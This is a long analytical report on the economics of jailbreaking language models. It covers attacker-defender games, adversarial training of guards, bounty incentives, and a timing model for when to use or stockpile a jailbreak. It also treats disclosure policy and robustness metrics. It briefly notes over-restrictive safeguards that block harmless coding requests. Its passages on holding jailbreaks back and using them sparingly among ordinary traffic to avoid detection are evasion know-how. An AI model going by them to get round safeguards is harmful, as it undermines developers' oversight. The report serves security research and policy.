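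This scoring doesn't penalize refusals, so a defender that refused every message would get the best possible result. A commercial developer couldn't refuse everything, so a realistic version of the game would have to penalize refusing harmless requests.

A conversation has far too many possible continuations to work through, so Han and Zhu look only at prompts close to the current one. They set *v* to 1 if the current conversation has produced a jailbreak and to 0 otherwise, and they use *v̄* for the average success rate of nearby variations. If *v* = 0, the conversation is in local equilibrium when *v̄* ≤ *v* + ε, where ε is a small allowance for imperfect blocking. This gives three regimes:

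- defender error, where the attacker has already succeeded although the defender could have blocked the attempt
- fragile safety, where the defender has stopped the current prompt but many nearby ones would work
- local equilibrium, where the defender has stopped the current prompt and hardly any nearby ones would work

If a model refuses a prompt but complies with 40 of 100 close variations, for example, *v̄* is 0.4 and its safety is fragile.

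Han and Zhu's defence tries to reach local equilibrium by running its own attacks on the model. It searches for jailbreaks near the current prompt, stores those that work, and blocks any new prompt close in meaning to one of them or to an earlier successful attack. Han and Zhu tested it against two automated attackers. The basic one explores widely by writing variations on earlier prompts. The guided one runs several trial conversations and continues from those with the most jailbreaks. The table gives the number of jailbreaks in 100 rounds, averaged over five runs.

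| Target model | Basic attacker, no defence | Basic attacker, defence | Guided attacker, no defence | Guided attacker, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.2 | 19.4 | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 29.4 | 7.4 | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.2 | 14.2 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

The defence reduced jailbreaks in every case, but by a smaller proportion against the guided attacker, which also did better in longer tests. On DeepSeek, the defence prevented 71% of that attacker's jailbreaks in tests of 50 rounds, 62% in tests of 100 and 50% in tests of 200. The guided attacker succeeded in 10% of rounds in the shortest defended tests and 20% in the longest, so it apparently learned to get around the blocks, although Han and Zhu say that further variations in the defended area bring the attacker diminishing returns.

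It is also unclear how the defence achieved its largest reduction. On DeepSeek, the basic attacker made about 28 fewer jailbreaks per run, but the defence blocked only about 11 prompts. Perhaps each block also steered the search away from other prompts that would have worked. The researchers take the small number of blocks as a sign that the defence wouldn't bother ordinary users, but they didn't test it on harmless requests.

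This models how an attacker searches through a dialogue more than how one chooses among technique families. The program can use role-play to produce a new prompt, but the attacker never decides to give up role-play for encoding. Han and Zhu plotted the successful prompts by meaning and found dense clusters when the defence was absent, but they didn't label the clusters by technique. If each cluster turned out to be a technique family, blocking one and watching the attacker move to another would resemble the two-family game.

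### Attackers and defenders that train together

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) let both attackers and defenders keep adapting. Their main subject is code security, but they also ran the method on jailbreaks. They trained four attackers and four guards, all small variations on the same 7-billion-parameter model. An attacker rewrote a harmful request, and a guard decided whether to let the prompt through to a target model. The attacker earned a reward only if the target's reply was harmful, and earned more when the guards were less inclined to block the prompt. Every 50 rounds, the researchers replaced the weakest member of each group with an altered copy of a stronger one or a cross between two stronger ones.

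They then tested the best guard on 1,725 public prompts not used in training, about half of them harmless. Without a guard, 36.0% of the prompts got a harmful reply. WildGuard, an existing guard of the same size, lowered this to 8.9%, a guard trained with a single attacker lowered it to 8.2%, and the guard from the population lowered it to 4.6%. A second AI judge gave similar results. Wrong refusals rose only slightly, from 2.1% of a separate set of safe prompts without any guard to 3.8% with the guard from the population.

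The attackers improved too. Over this training, their success rate against WildGuard, which never changed, rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. The final attackers succeeded 18.6% of the time against a guard trained with unchanging attackers, but 9.3% of the time against the guard that had trained with them. Some of that difference must come from familiarity, because the second guard had seen these attackers or their predecessors many times. The 4.6% is a better estimate of how that guard would do against unfamiliar attackers.

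In the two-family game, the developer can defend against one family of techniques only by weakening its defense against the other, so an attacker can benefit from returning to an old technique. Pahwa and colleagues found no sign of this. Attackers from a quarter of the way and halfway through training succeeded only 5.1% and 6.4% of the time against the final guard, which evidently still worked against the older tactics. A developer who can train one guard against everything may face a much milder trade-off than the one in the game, whose numbers are invented.

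The experiment doesn't show which techniques attackers would choose freely, because the researchers pushed for variety across six families, including role-play, ciphers and splitting, and retired attackers partly for being too similar to the others. In the code version, they also tested training without this pressure or the retirements. The attackers then used a narrower range of ways to hide a flaw, and training collapsed in five of 12 runs rather than one. Attackers that only follow their rewards may therefore settle on a few techniques even when the defender is learning to stop them, which a player in the two-family game should not do.

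### When only the first finder gets paid

Rivals matter most in contests and bounty programmes that turn down duplicates.

Suppose family A has six unclaimed prizes, family B has three of the same value, and everyone is equally skilled. If 90 people choose between them and someone eventually finds every prize, they will spread out until the expected reward per head is the same in both:

6/*n*ᴬ = 3/*n*ᴮ, so *n*ᴬ = 2*n*ᴮ

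Sixty people work on A and 30 on B, and each can expect 0.1 of a prize. If 75 had chosen A, each of them could expect only 0.08, while each of the 15 on B could expect 0.2, so some of the 75 would do better to switch to B.

Attackers competing with rivals therefore put more effort into the richer family, whereas attackers facing a responsive developer put less into the stronger one. Crowding can also drive attackers away from a family that still works well. Once people have claimed four of A's six prizes, B has more left, so most of those still looking should work on B.

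The clearest evidence comes from people who hunt for software bugs. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website where companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Most programmes had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch, then the number fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, the tenth week brings about 40% as many discoveries as the first. However, discoveries at Twitter stayed almost constant, and those at the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

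Later bugs in a programme earned higher rewards on average, but not by enough to offset the falling chance of finding them. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* models the expected payoff from looking for another bug as the chance of finding it multiplied by the reward. If the chance falls by 20% with each discovery, the reward has to rise by 25% to keep the payoff level. Within one programme, the paper estimates that the expected payoff for the *k*th bug falls as about *k*^−0.45, so the tenth is worth about 35% as much as the first. Across several programmes, the payoff rises as *k*^0.19, which makes the tenth bug worth about 55% more than the first. New programmes opened about every two months, and each one reduced the number of reports that existing programmes received. The data didn't support the researchers' expectation that older programmes would lose the most.

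Maillart and colleagues conclude that bug hunters move to new programmes because it pays. Their figures fit this well, but cover only rewarded bugs, not the hours people spent or the searches that found nothing. Hunters may also move for reasons other than crowding. The researchers favour a theory in which each person's skills and habits lead them to find some bugs and miss others. Someone who has found all the bugs that suit their skills would benefit from a new programme even without rivals.

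Bug hunters who switch programmes choose a new target but may keep using the same techniques. The closest parallel among jailbreakers is rushing to attack each new model with familiar methods, rather than switching techniques, such as from role-play to encoding. A contest that pays only once for each behaviour on each model would encourage this rush more than Gray Swan's 2025 contest, which also rewarded repeated successes.

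### Attackers who avoid new work

Criminals who attack large numbers of computers seem to behave differently from bug hunters. They use the same exploits, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for years. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites a count in which web attackers use only about 100 of some 50,000 known vulnerabilities. The researchers attribute this to cost, because an attacker has to pay up front to develop a new exploit, while an old one keeps earning money and loses its value slowly as people update their computers.

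An invented example shows why waiting can pay. An exploit earns $1,000 in its first month, and its earnings fall by 3% a month. A replacement costs $5,000 and would bring earnings back to $1,000, after which they would fall at the same rate. Replacing the exploit after one month would add $30 in the next month and only about $1,000 in total. The old exploit takes six months to weaken enough for the extra earnings to cover the cost of replacing it.

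In the researchers' own model, the attacker postpones a new exploit if

*C*/(*rN*) > δ/(λ + δ) × (θ₂ − θ₁)

Here *C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* is the revenue per computer, and *N* is the number of potential targets. λ is the rate at which people fix their computers, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The old exploits reach a share θ₁ of the targets, and adding the new one raises this to θ₂. If the old and new exploits work on the same version of the same program, θ₂ equals θ₁, and any cost makes the attacker wait. The model therefore predicts one exploit per software version, a preference for flaws that are easy to exploit, and long gaps before attackers adopt anything new.

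To test this, Allodi and colleagues used Symantec's security records, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They collected the data in July 2013 and built about 2.3 million observations, each describing two successive attacks on similar computers. The second attack usually exploited the same vulnerability as the first, and this remained more likely than exploiting a new one for up to about 800 days after the first attack. At 1,000 days, about 20% of the pairs still involved the same exploit. An earlier version of the study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), estimated that an exploit lasts about two years and found that new exploits arrived in step with software updates, not with the discovery of vulnerabilities.

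Attacks on a second vulnerability in the same version of a program were rare, as the model predicts, although the results for server software were mixed. The main exception was Internet Explorer, due to a single pair of vulnerabilities. The published exploit code for one was a rearranged copy of the code for the other, with different variable names. The second exploit took almost no work to make, so an attacker who dislikes work had no reason to avoid it.

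The data clearly show that old exploits stayed in use, but are weaker evidence that attackers were avoiding work. Allodi and colleagues couldn't link attacks to individuals, so they never saw anyone decide to keep an exploit. They acknowledge that only a few people may have had the skill to write new ones, though they think the competitive underground markets make this unlikely. Attackers may also have had trouble finding suppliers, and some old attacks may have come from infected machines that nobody was still directing. Symantec's products recorded only the attacks they recognised, so the data probably omit some new exploits.

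### How much of this applies to jailbreaks?

The Internet Explorer exception may be a better guide to jailbreaks than the main result. A software exploit takes expert work, whereas slight rewording was often enough to revive a blocked jailbreak on ChatGPT in late 2023. When rewording takes so little work, an attacker who wants to avoid work should change the text often but keep using the same family of techniques. This fits the continued use of storytelling and expert personas long after developers had blocked the famous prompts. A jailbreak that takes specialists many hours to find is more like a software exploit, so its owner has more reason to keep using it.

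Jailbreaks can also lose their value more suddenly than software exploits. Software owners install updates at different times, so an exploit can make money for years after a fix comes out. A company that runs its own model can update it for every user at once, so a jailbreak may stop working within a day, and the attacker then has to look for a replacement immediately. Open-weight models, which no vendor can patch, are closer to the situation that Allodi and colleagues studied.

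The theory also assumes that keeping an old exploit in use takes almost no effort compared with making a new one. Someone who relies on a jailbreak of a commercial model may have to replace closed accounts and reword the prompt after each update. Allodi and colleagues say that attackers might still avoid work if upkeep took a lot of effort, but that their behaviour could follow a different pattern.

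Suppose the attacker in the two-family game already knows A, and using B takes extra effort equivalent to losing 10 percentage points of success per attempt. In equilibrium, the attacker still uses A only 37.5% of the time, because the attacker's mix must leave the developer indifferent between concentrating on A and on B, and the attacker's effort doesn't affect the developer's payoff. The developer's mix changes instead. The developer concentrates on A 75% of the time, up from 62.5%, which makes B succeed often enough to offset the extra effort.

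The work-averse model would predict that the attacker stays with A. The two predictions differ because the models make different assumptions about how fast the developer responds. In the game, the developer responds fully to whatever attackers prefer, so a favourite technique stops being worthwhile straight away. In the work-averse model, defences improve at a steady rate whatever the attacker does, so a favourite technique can remain worthwhile for years. Attackers on a closely monitored commercial service should therefore behave more like those in the game, while attackers who use open-weight models or neglected services should be slower to change techniques.

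## When do attackers use, share, sell or withhold a new jailbreak?

Someone who finds a new jailbreak can use it, publish it, report it for a reward, sell it or keep it for later. A developer may notice a jailbreak that people are using, and will almost certainly try to block one that somebody publishes. A jailbreak kept secret for later may last longer, but the finder earns nothing from it in the meantime, and it can stop working before they use it.

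### A model of how long to wait

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post from July 2026, offers a simple model of how attackers decide whether to use a jailbreak now or save it. The longer an attacker holds a jailbreak, the less likely it is to work, because developers keep improving their safeguards. But AI models are also becoming more capable, so a jailbreak that still works later will be worth more.

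Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life, the time in which the chance that it still works falls by half. Let τ be the time in which the capability of AI models doubles. Using the jailbreak today is worth one unit, and every doubling adds another unit. Someone who could make $100 with it today could therefore make $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting Δ months and then using it once is

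*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it is worth if it does. To find the best delay, it is easier to work with the logarithm of *U*, which peaks at the same point:

ln *U* = −Δ ln 2/*h* + ln(1 + Δ/τ)

Its slope is 1/(τ + Δ) − ln 2/*h*. Another month of waiting raises the value by a proportion that shrinks over time, while the risk of losing the jailbreak stays the same every month. The attacker should wait until the two are equal, or not at all if the risk is already larger:

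Δ* = max(0, *h*/ln 2 − τ)

The post takes τ from the research organisation METR, which finds that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles roughly every 4.3 months.

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 4.0 | 1.9 |

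Waiting increases the attacker's average gain only if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than τ ln 2, or about three months. Even with a half-life of six months, the attacker gains only about 22% on average by waiting and has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. An attacker who needs the money or dislikes risk might reasonably use the jailbreak straight away.

The post concludes that we may be overestimating current safeguards, because attackers are keeping their strongest jailbreaks for better models. Its author thinks it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups are stockpiling them, but doesn't give an example. The post also suggests that some skilled hackers haven't started jailbreaking because models are still too weak to help them. In that case, stronger attacks could appear later even if nobody is holding any back now.

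### How long does a jailbreak last?

The half-life is the hardest number to estimate, because outsiders can't test jailbreaks they don't know about. Some rough evidence comes from 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models and sells a scanner that tests them. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* reports that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The last count is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before testing finished.

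If those 11 were all among the original 130, about 8% still worked after both changes of model. An attacker who had saved one of the 130 at random would have broken even only if jailbreaking Fable 5 was worth about 12 times as much as jailbreaking Opus 4.7. Secret jailbreaks may last longer, since developers have had a chance to study the known ones.

The losses were also uneven. About 30% of the jailbreaks stopped working between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and about 88% of the rest stopped working between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The timing model spreads the risk of failure evenly over the months, but an attacker waiting for a more capable model has to wait for a release, which may be when the jailbreak is most likely to fail.

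Software exploits can stay secret for much longer. Ablon and Bogart, whose estimate the post cites, put the median time before somebody discovers and discloses the underlying flaw at about five years. (Allodi and colleagues instead measured how long criminals keep using exploits for flaws that are already known.) If the half-life were five years, an attacker following the model would wait almost seven years, during which AI capability would double 19 times. An attacker would be unwise to plan on a jailbreak lasting that long, because AI companies frequently retrain their models and replace their filters, whereas a software flaw can sit untouched in old code for years.

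### More than one use, and more than one holder

The model assumes that the attacker uses the jailbreak only once. *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when a government should use a secret cyberweapon, and allows for the weapon to be used more than once. Axelrod and Iliev define a weapon's persistence as the chance that it will still work later if its owner doesn't use it now, and its stealth as the same chance if the owner does use it now. High persistence favours waiting, and high stealth favours using the weapon early.

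The jailbreak with a half-life of six months has a persistence of 60% over 4.4 months. If it still works then, it is worth 2 units, so saving it has an expected value of 1.2. Using it now and trying it again later has an expected value of 1 + 2*s*, where *s* is its stealth over the same period. This is better than saving it when *s* is above about 0.1. With a half-life of 12 months and a wait of 13 months, the threshold is about 0.22.

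So the advice to wait holds only if a first use would almost certainly ruin the jailbreak. An attacker who can hide a few requests among ordinary traffic would do better to start at once and use the jailbreak sparingly. The post briefly suggests that groups may be "limiting their use" of good jailbreaks in this way. If so, companies' logs may already contain traces of them, though perhaps too few to recognise.

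Rivals who already have the jailbreak are another reason to use it sooner. The half-life in the model can include the chance that somebody else finds the jailbreak and reports it, but it doesn't account for rivals who are deciding when to use it. Suppose the jailbreak would have a half-life of 12 months if nobody used it, and rivals' use alone would give it a half-life of six months. Together, the two risks give a half-life of four months (1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4), and the best delay drops from 13 months to about six weeks. Rivals who make the same calculation will also act sooner, which shortens the half-life further.

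The model's result depends heavily on how the jailbreak's value grows, as the post acknowledges. If the value doubled whenever capability did, an attacker with a half-life of under 4.3 months should act now, while one with a longer half-life should wait indefinitely. Growth could also be slower than the model assumes. An attacker can use an open-weight model without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak is worth only the difference between what the protected model and the open one can do. If open models improve fast enough to keep this difference constant, the attacker gains nothing by waiting.

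Attackers also have little reason to withhold a jailbreak that is easy to replace. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 cheaply. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost of finding one above $14,200. Stockpiled jailbreaks are therefore most likely to be for the best-protected models.

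### What bounties and contests pay for

Rewards give people a reason to reveal jailbreaks now, but usually only certain kinds. OpenAI's public safety bounty doesn't pay for ordinary jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that the program covers problems such as text that hijacks an AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Weaknesses that are widely known or easy to find don't qualify. The bounty therefore gives red-teamers a reason to look for new, reliable prompt injections, but not to refine a well-known role-play jailbreak.

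For biological risks, OpenAI runs private campaigns that pay for universal jailbreaks. According to Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, writing in AI Frontiers, researchers who join these campaigns or Anthropic's similar programme have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and let the company grade their findings by criteria they can't see. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, replies and findings. Anthropic's forbids participants to discuss even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless the company consents.

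Paying only for universal jailbreaks strongly favours techniques that work on many questions. In early 2025, Anthropic offered $15,000 for a jailbreak that got Claude to answer all ten forbidden questions in a set. If a jailbreak has a 60% chance of working on each question, and the results are independent, its chance of working on all ten is only 0.6%. At 90% per question, that chance rises to 35%. Somebody with a narrow jailbreak would get nothing, so had no financial reason to report it. BGR's *Anthropic Dares You To Try To Jailbreak Claude AI* reports that more than 180 researchers had already spent over 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without success. Divided over those hours, one $15,000 prize would have come to about $5 an hour.

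A scoring formula can reward breadth more gradually. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 25% of the score on the share of AI companies affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on the range of subjects and 30% on the fidelity of the output. A jailbreak that affects three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95 out of 10. A jailbreak with perfect fidelity would score 3.8 if it affected only two models from one company and nobody could adapt it to other subjects.

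Gray Swan's latest contest, which began on 20 October 2026, steers people towards attacks on agents because it covers only indirect prompt injection. It offers $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the organisers planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. An entrant might save a technique for a week or two in case a later scenario suits it better, but the closing date limits how long waiting can be useful.

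Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacks on agents require more technical skill. The best performer in the original arena, which opened in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. The new arena offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and top performers may be invited to do paid testing work or to join private contests under non-disclosure agreements. For a newcomer, showing a good technique early could therefore be worth more than the prize. Gray Swan depends on attracting such people, so Fredrikson has an interest in making this path sound accessible.

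### Selling instead

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak may sell it on the black market. A buyer will want proof that the jailbreak works, but anyone who sees the text can copy it without paying. The seller can get around this by running the buyer's test questions, or by selling access to a jailbroken model while keeping the method hidden, as Trim did with his hacking tool.

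Every extra customer also increases the risk that the developer will notice, so a jailbreak should be worth most to someone who can be its only user. But a buyer can't easily check that the seller hasn't sold it to others. The darknet prices reported earlier are for subscriptions to chatbots, many of which contained no jailbreak of a commercial model. They are a poor guide to what a criminal or a government would pay for exclusive use of a universal jailbreak, so it is hard to tell how large a bounty must be to compete.

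### What happened when Amazon reported a jailbreak

Reporting a jailbreak can also have political consequences, as Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026.

Amazon apparently told Anthropic first. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly discussed the finding with US officials while raising broader concerns about advanced models. On the evening of 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it, including the company's own employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic supplies to selected partners. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable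 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

The letter to Anthropic cited national security but gave no details. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), Amazon's report reportedly described a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and the White House was worried about China's access to the model. The concern had some basis, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials had just learned of one gap in the safeguards and couldn't know what else the safeguards might miss.

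Anthropic objected the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that every company's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

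Personal relations may have mattered too, though the evidence here is one anonymous source. Willison quotes a press report in which the source, described as familiar with the administration's thinking, suggested that the dispute might be settled by an "attitude fix" that stopped officials from feeling dismissed.

When Anthropic repeated Amazon's exploit-writing test on other models, all of them, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. The outputs in Amazon's report therefore gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But we can't infer from a weak model's success on an easy vulnerability what the same jailbreak could have got from Fable 5 on a hard one. Anthropic, whose product was at stake, says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

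Amazon's technique was nearly useless within three weeks after Amazon reported it, because Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

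0DIN, writing during the suspension, attributed it to a widely shared jailbreak that Pliny the Liberator had published days earlier. In its later account, Anthropic names Amazon's report as the cause. Pliny's post may have added to the pressure, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it prompted the order.

The dispute also affected OpenAI. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government decided to restrict access to GPT-5.6. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* says that OpenAI was nervous and chose to release the model in stages. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI agreed to what the government wanted, but it is unclear who made the decision.

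Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic. They attribute this openness to government pressure, since Anthropic's biology programme remains closed. Anthropic has also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks.

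### A shared scale for severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious Amazon's finding was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4 that scores a jailbreak on breadth, effort, discoverability and how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools. A jailbreak that scores zero on the last measure gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Amazon's finding would get that rating if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in it. Techzine agrees that the jailbreak was minor but accuses the company of trying to write the industry's rules.

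The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic helped found, published a similar system in November 2026. It also uses four scores, each from 0 to 3, and gives the most weight to the gain over existing tools. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

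Both systems judge a jailbreak against the tools available at the time, so its rating can fall as other models become equally capable. But under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and the maximum once it is public. Someone who wants a developer to treat a jailbreak as urgent could therefore raise its rating by posting it.

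### Pliny's claim to be holding one back

Pliny the Liberator usually publishes quickly. In August 2025, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with a $500,000 challenge to find new risks in them. Pliny posted a jailbreak on X almost immediately instead of submitting it privately, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). The timing model works very differently for someone whose reward is attention, because a jailbreak of a new model attracts the most interest in its first days and someone else may publish one first.

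On 24 July 2026, however, Pliny publicly claimed to be withholding a universal jailbreak. No developer or independent tester is known to have confirmed this. Pliny's record of producing jailbreaks makes the claim plausible, but claiming to have a secret jailbreak takes no effort and can attract some of the same attention as publishing one.

Five days later, FAR.AI reported that 1,500 attacks on each of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had produced no universal jailbreak. This is only slight evidence against Pliny, because the attacks combined techniques that were already public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that other researchers found universal jailbreaks that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so a model can pass FAR.AI's test and still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak.

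A jailbreaker could support a claim like this without publishing the jailbreak's text. An independent tester could choose a set of forbidden requests, have the jailbreaker run them, and report how many worked. But the developer would probably see the attempts in its logs, so the test could reveal the jailbreak to the developer.

### Full, partial and delayed disclosure

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the jailbreak immediately. Users learn that the model is unsafe, other researchers can check the finding, and the developer comes under pressure to fix the flaw. Attackers can also copy the text, as Tensor Trust's players did with attacks that had beaten them.

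Whether publishing a jailbreak does more good than harm depends largely on how the developer would respond to a private report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five attackers already know the jailbreak. If the developer would fix it 30 days after a private report, those five would have 150 attacker-days (five attackers times 30 days) to use it. If publication would get it fixed in two days but give it to another 200 attackers, the total would be 410, so the private report would be better. But if the developer would ignore a private report for a year, the total would be 1,825, so publication would be better. This comparison leaves out other companies' models, where the published jailbreak may keep working.

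Some developers seem to ignore reports of jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that such programmes are the wrong tool because fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They also suspect that companies fear creating a record that could be used against them in court.

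Even so, they consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. They propose delayed disclosure, which has long been common for software flaws. The finder tells the developer privately, and may publish after a fix or after an embargo of a few months. A deadline makes it harder for the developer to ignore the report. An independent organisation would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and government body at the same time, and pay and credit the finder. The CERT Coordination Center has done much of this for software since 1988. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the centre, though companies don't have to respond.

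An embargo may protect people less from jailbreaks than from software flaws. If the developer's fix blocks only the reported wording, publishing the full text later shows attackers what to reword. If the jailbreak also works on open-weight models, no embargo is long enough, because people can keep using the old model files.

Partial disclosure avoids some of these problems. The finder reports which models are affected, how serious the jailbreak is and roughly how it works, but leaves out the prompt and the harmful replies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be free to publish this much after a fix or a reasonable delay, and to tell governments and other affected companies sooner. Most beginners couldn't turn such a summary into a working attack, but a skilled attacker sometimes could. Leaving out the details would also make it harder for outside researchers to check a developer's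 claim that the jailbreak was minor or that a fix had worked. An independent evaluator could check these claims if given the full text, which would not have to be made public.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave aren't neutral, since Gleave's organisation tests models for AI companies and their proposal would create more demand for outside testing. But developers also lose some reports because of non-disclosure agreements. AI Frontiers quotes one potential participant in OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, who found the subject interesting but thought signing was "a lot to ask". If people like this lose interest, someone else can still find and use the weaknesses they would have found. Any who find one anyway must choose, because of the agreement, between staying silent and posting it on X.

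## What do uneven and changing attacks do to measurements of robustness?

A model's attack success rate depends both on how weak the model is to each family of techniques and on how often attackers tried each family. If *pᵢ* is the success rate of family *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of attempts that used it, the overall rate is

*P* = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

The overall rate depends on the attackers (the *wᵢ*) as well as the model (the *pᵢ*), so it can rise or fall when attackers change techniques, even if the developer has changed nothing.

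### How two models can swap places

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions. The models are now old, but the results for two of them, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, show how much the mix of attacks affects measured robustness. Three of the attacks were popular prompts from JailbreakChat, and four others disguised the question, for instance by encoding it or translating it into Zulu. On average, the popular prompts succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-4 and 68% on PaLM 2, while the disguises succeeded 70% on GPT-4 and 20% on PaLM 2.

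The table gives four scores calculated from these averages.

| Score | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, if 90% of attempts use popular prompts | 43% | 63% |
| Average, if 50% of attempts use popular prompts | 55% | 44% |
| Worst family | 70% | 68% |
| At least one success in two attempts, one from each family | 82% | 74% |

(The last row assumes that the two attempts succeed or fail independently.)

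PaLM 2 looks weaker than GPT-4 if popular prompts make up more than about 65% of attempts, and stronger if they make up less. PaLM 2's average falls from 63% to 44% between the first two rows, and a company could easily mistake that drop for better safeguards. A fair comparison uses the same weights for both models or both dates, as statisticians adjust death rates for age before they compare countries. In contests, the weights come mostly from the few dozen entrants who make most of the attempts.

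A company can use the average to estimate how many attacks will get through if attackers keep behaving as they did during the test. The average is a poor measure of what a well-informed attacker could do, because that attacker would choose the family of techniques the model resists least.

The worst-family score is better for that purpose, but it depends on how researchers divide the techniques into families. Three of the four disguises worked on PaLM 2 at most 4% of the time, while the fourth, which used harmless-looking synonyms, worked 73% of the time. If synonyms counted as a separate family, PaLM 2's worst-family score would rise from 68% to 73%.

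A family of attacks can also look worst partly by chance. Suppose 20 families each have a true success rate of 5% against a model, and testers make 20 attempts with each. There is a 79% chance that at least one family will succeed in at least three of its 20 attempts (15%). Testers can avoid this error by measuring the success rate of whichever family looked worst again, using a fresh set of attempts.

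A within-budget score, such as Success@5, measures how often an attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts. The score means little unless the tester states that number. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, the fixed ranking broke GPT-5.2 on more than twice as many requests with five attacks as with one. The score also depends on the order of the attacks, and therefore on how much the attacker already knows.

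### What "no jailbreak found" supports

If each of *n* independent attempts on a model has the same chance *p* of working, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if all *n* attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 failures, the bound is about 1%.

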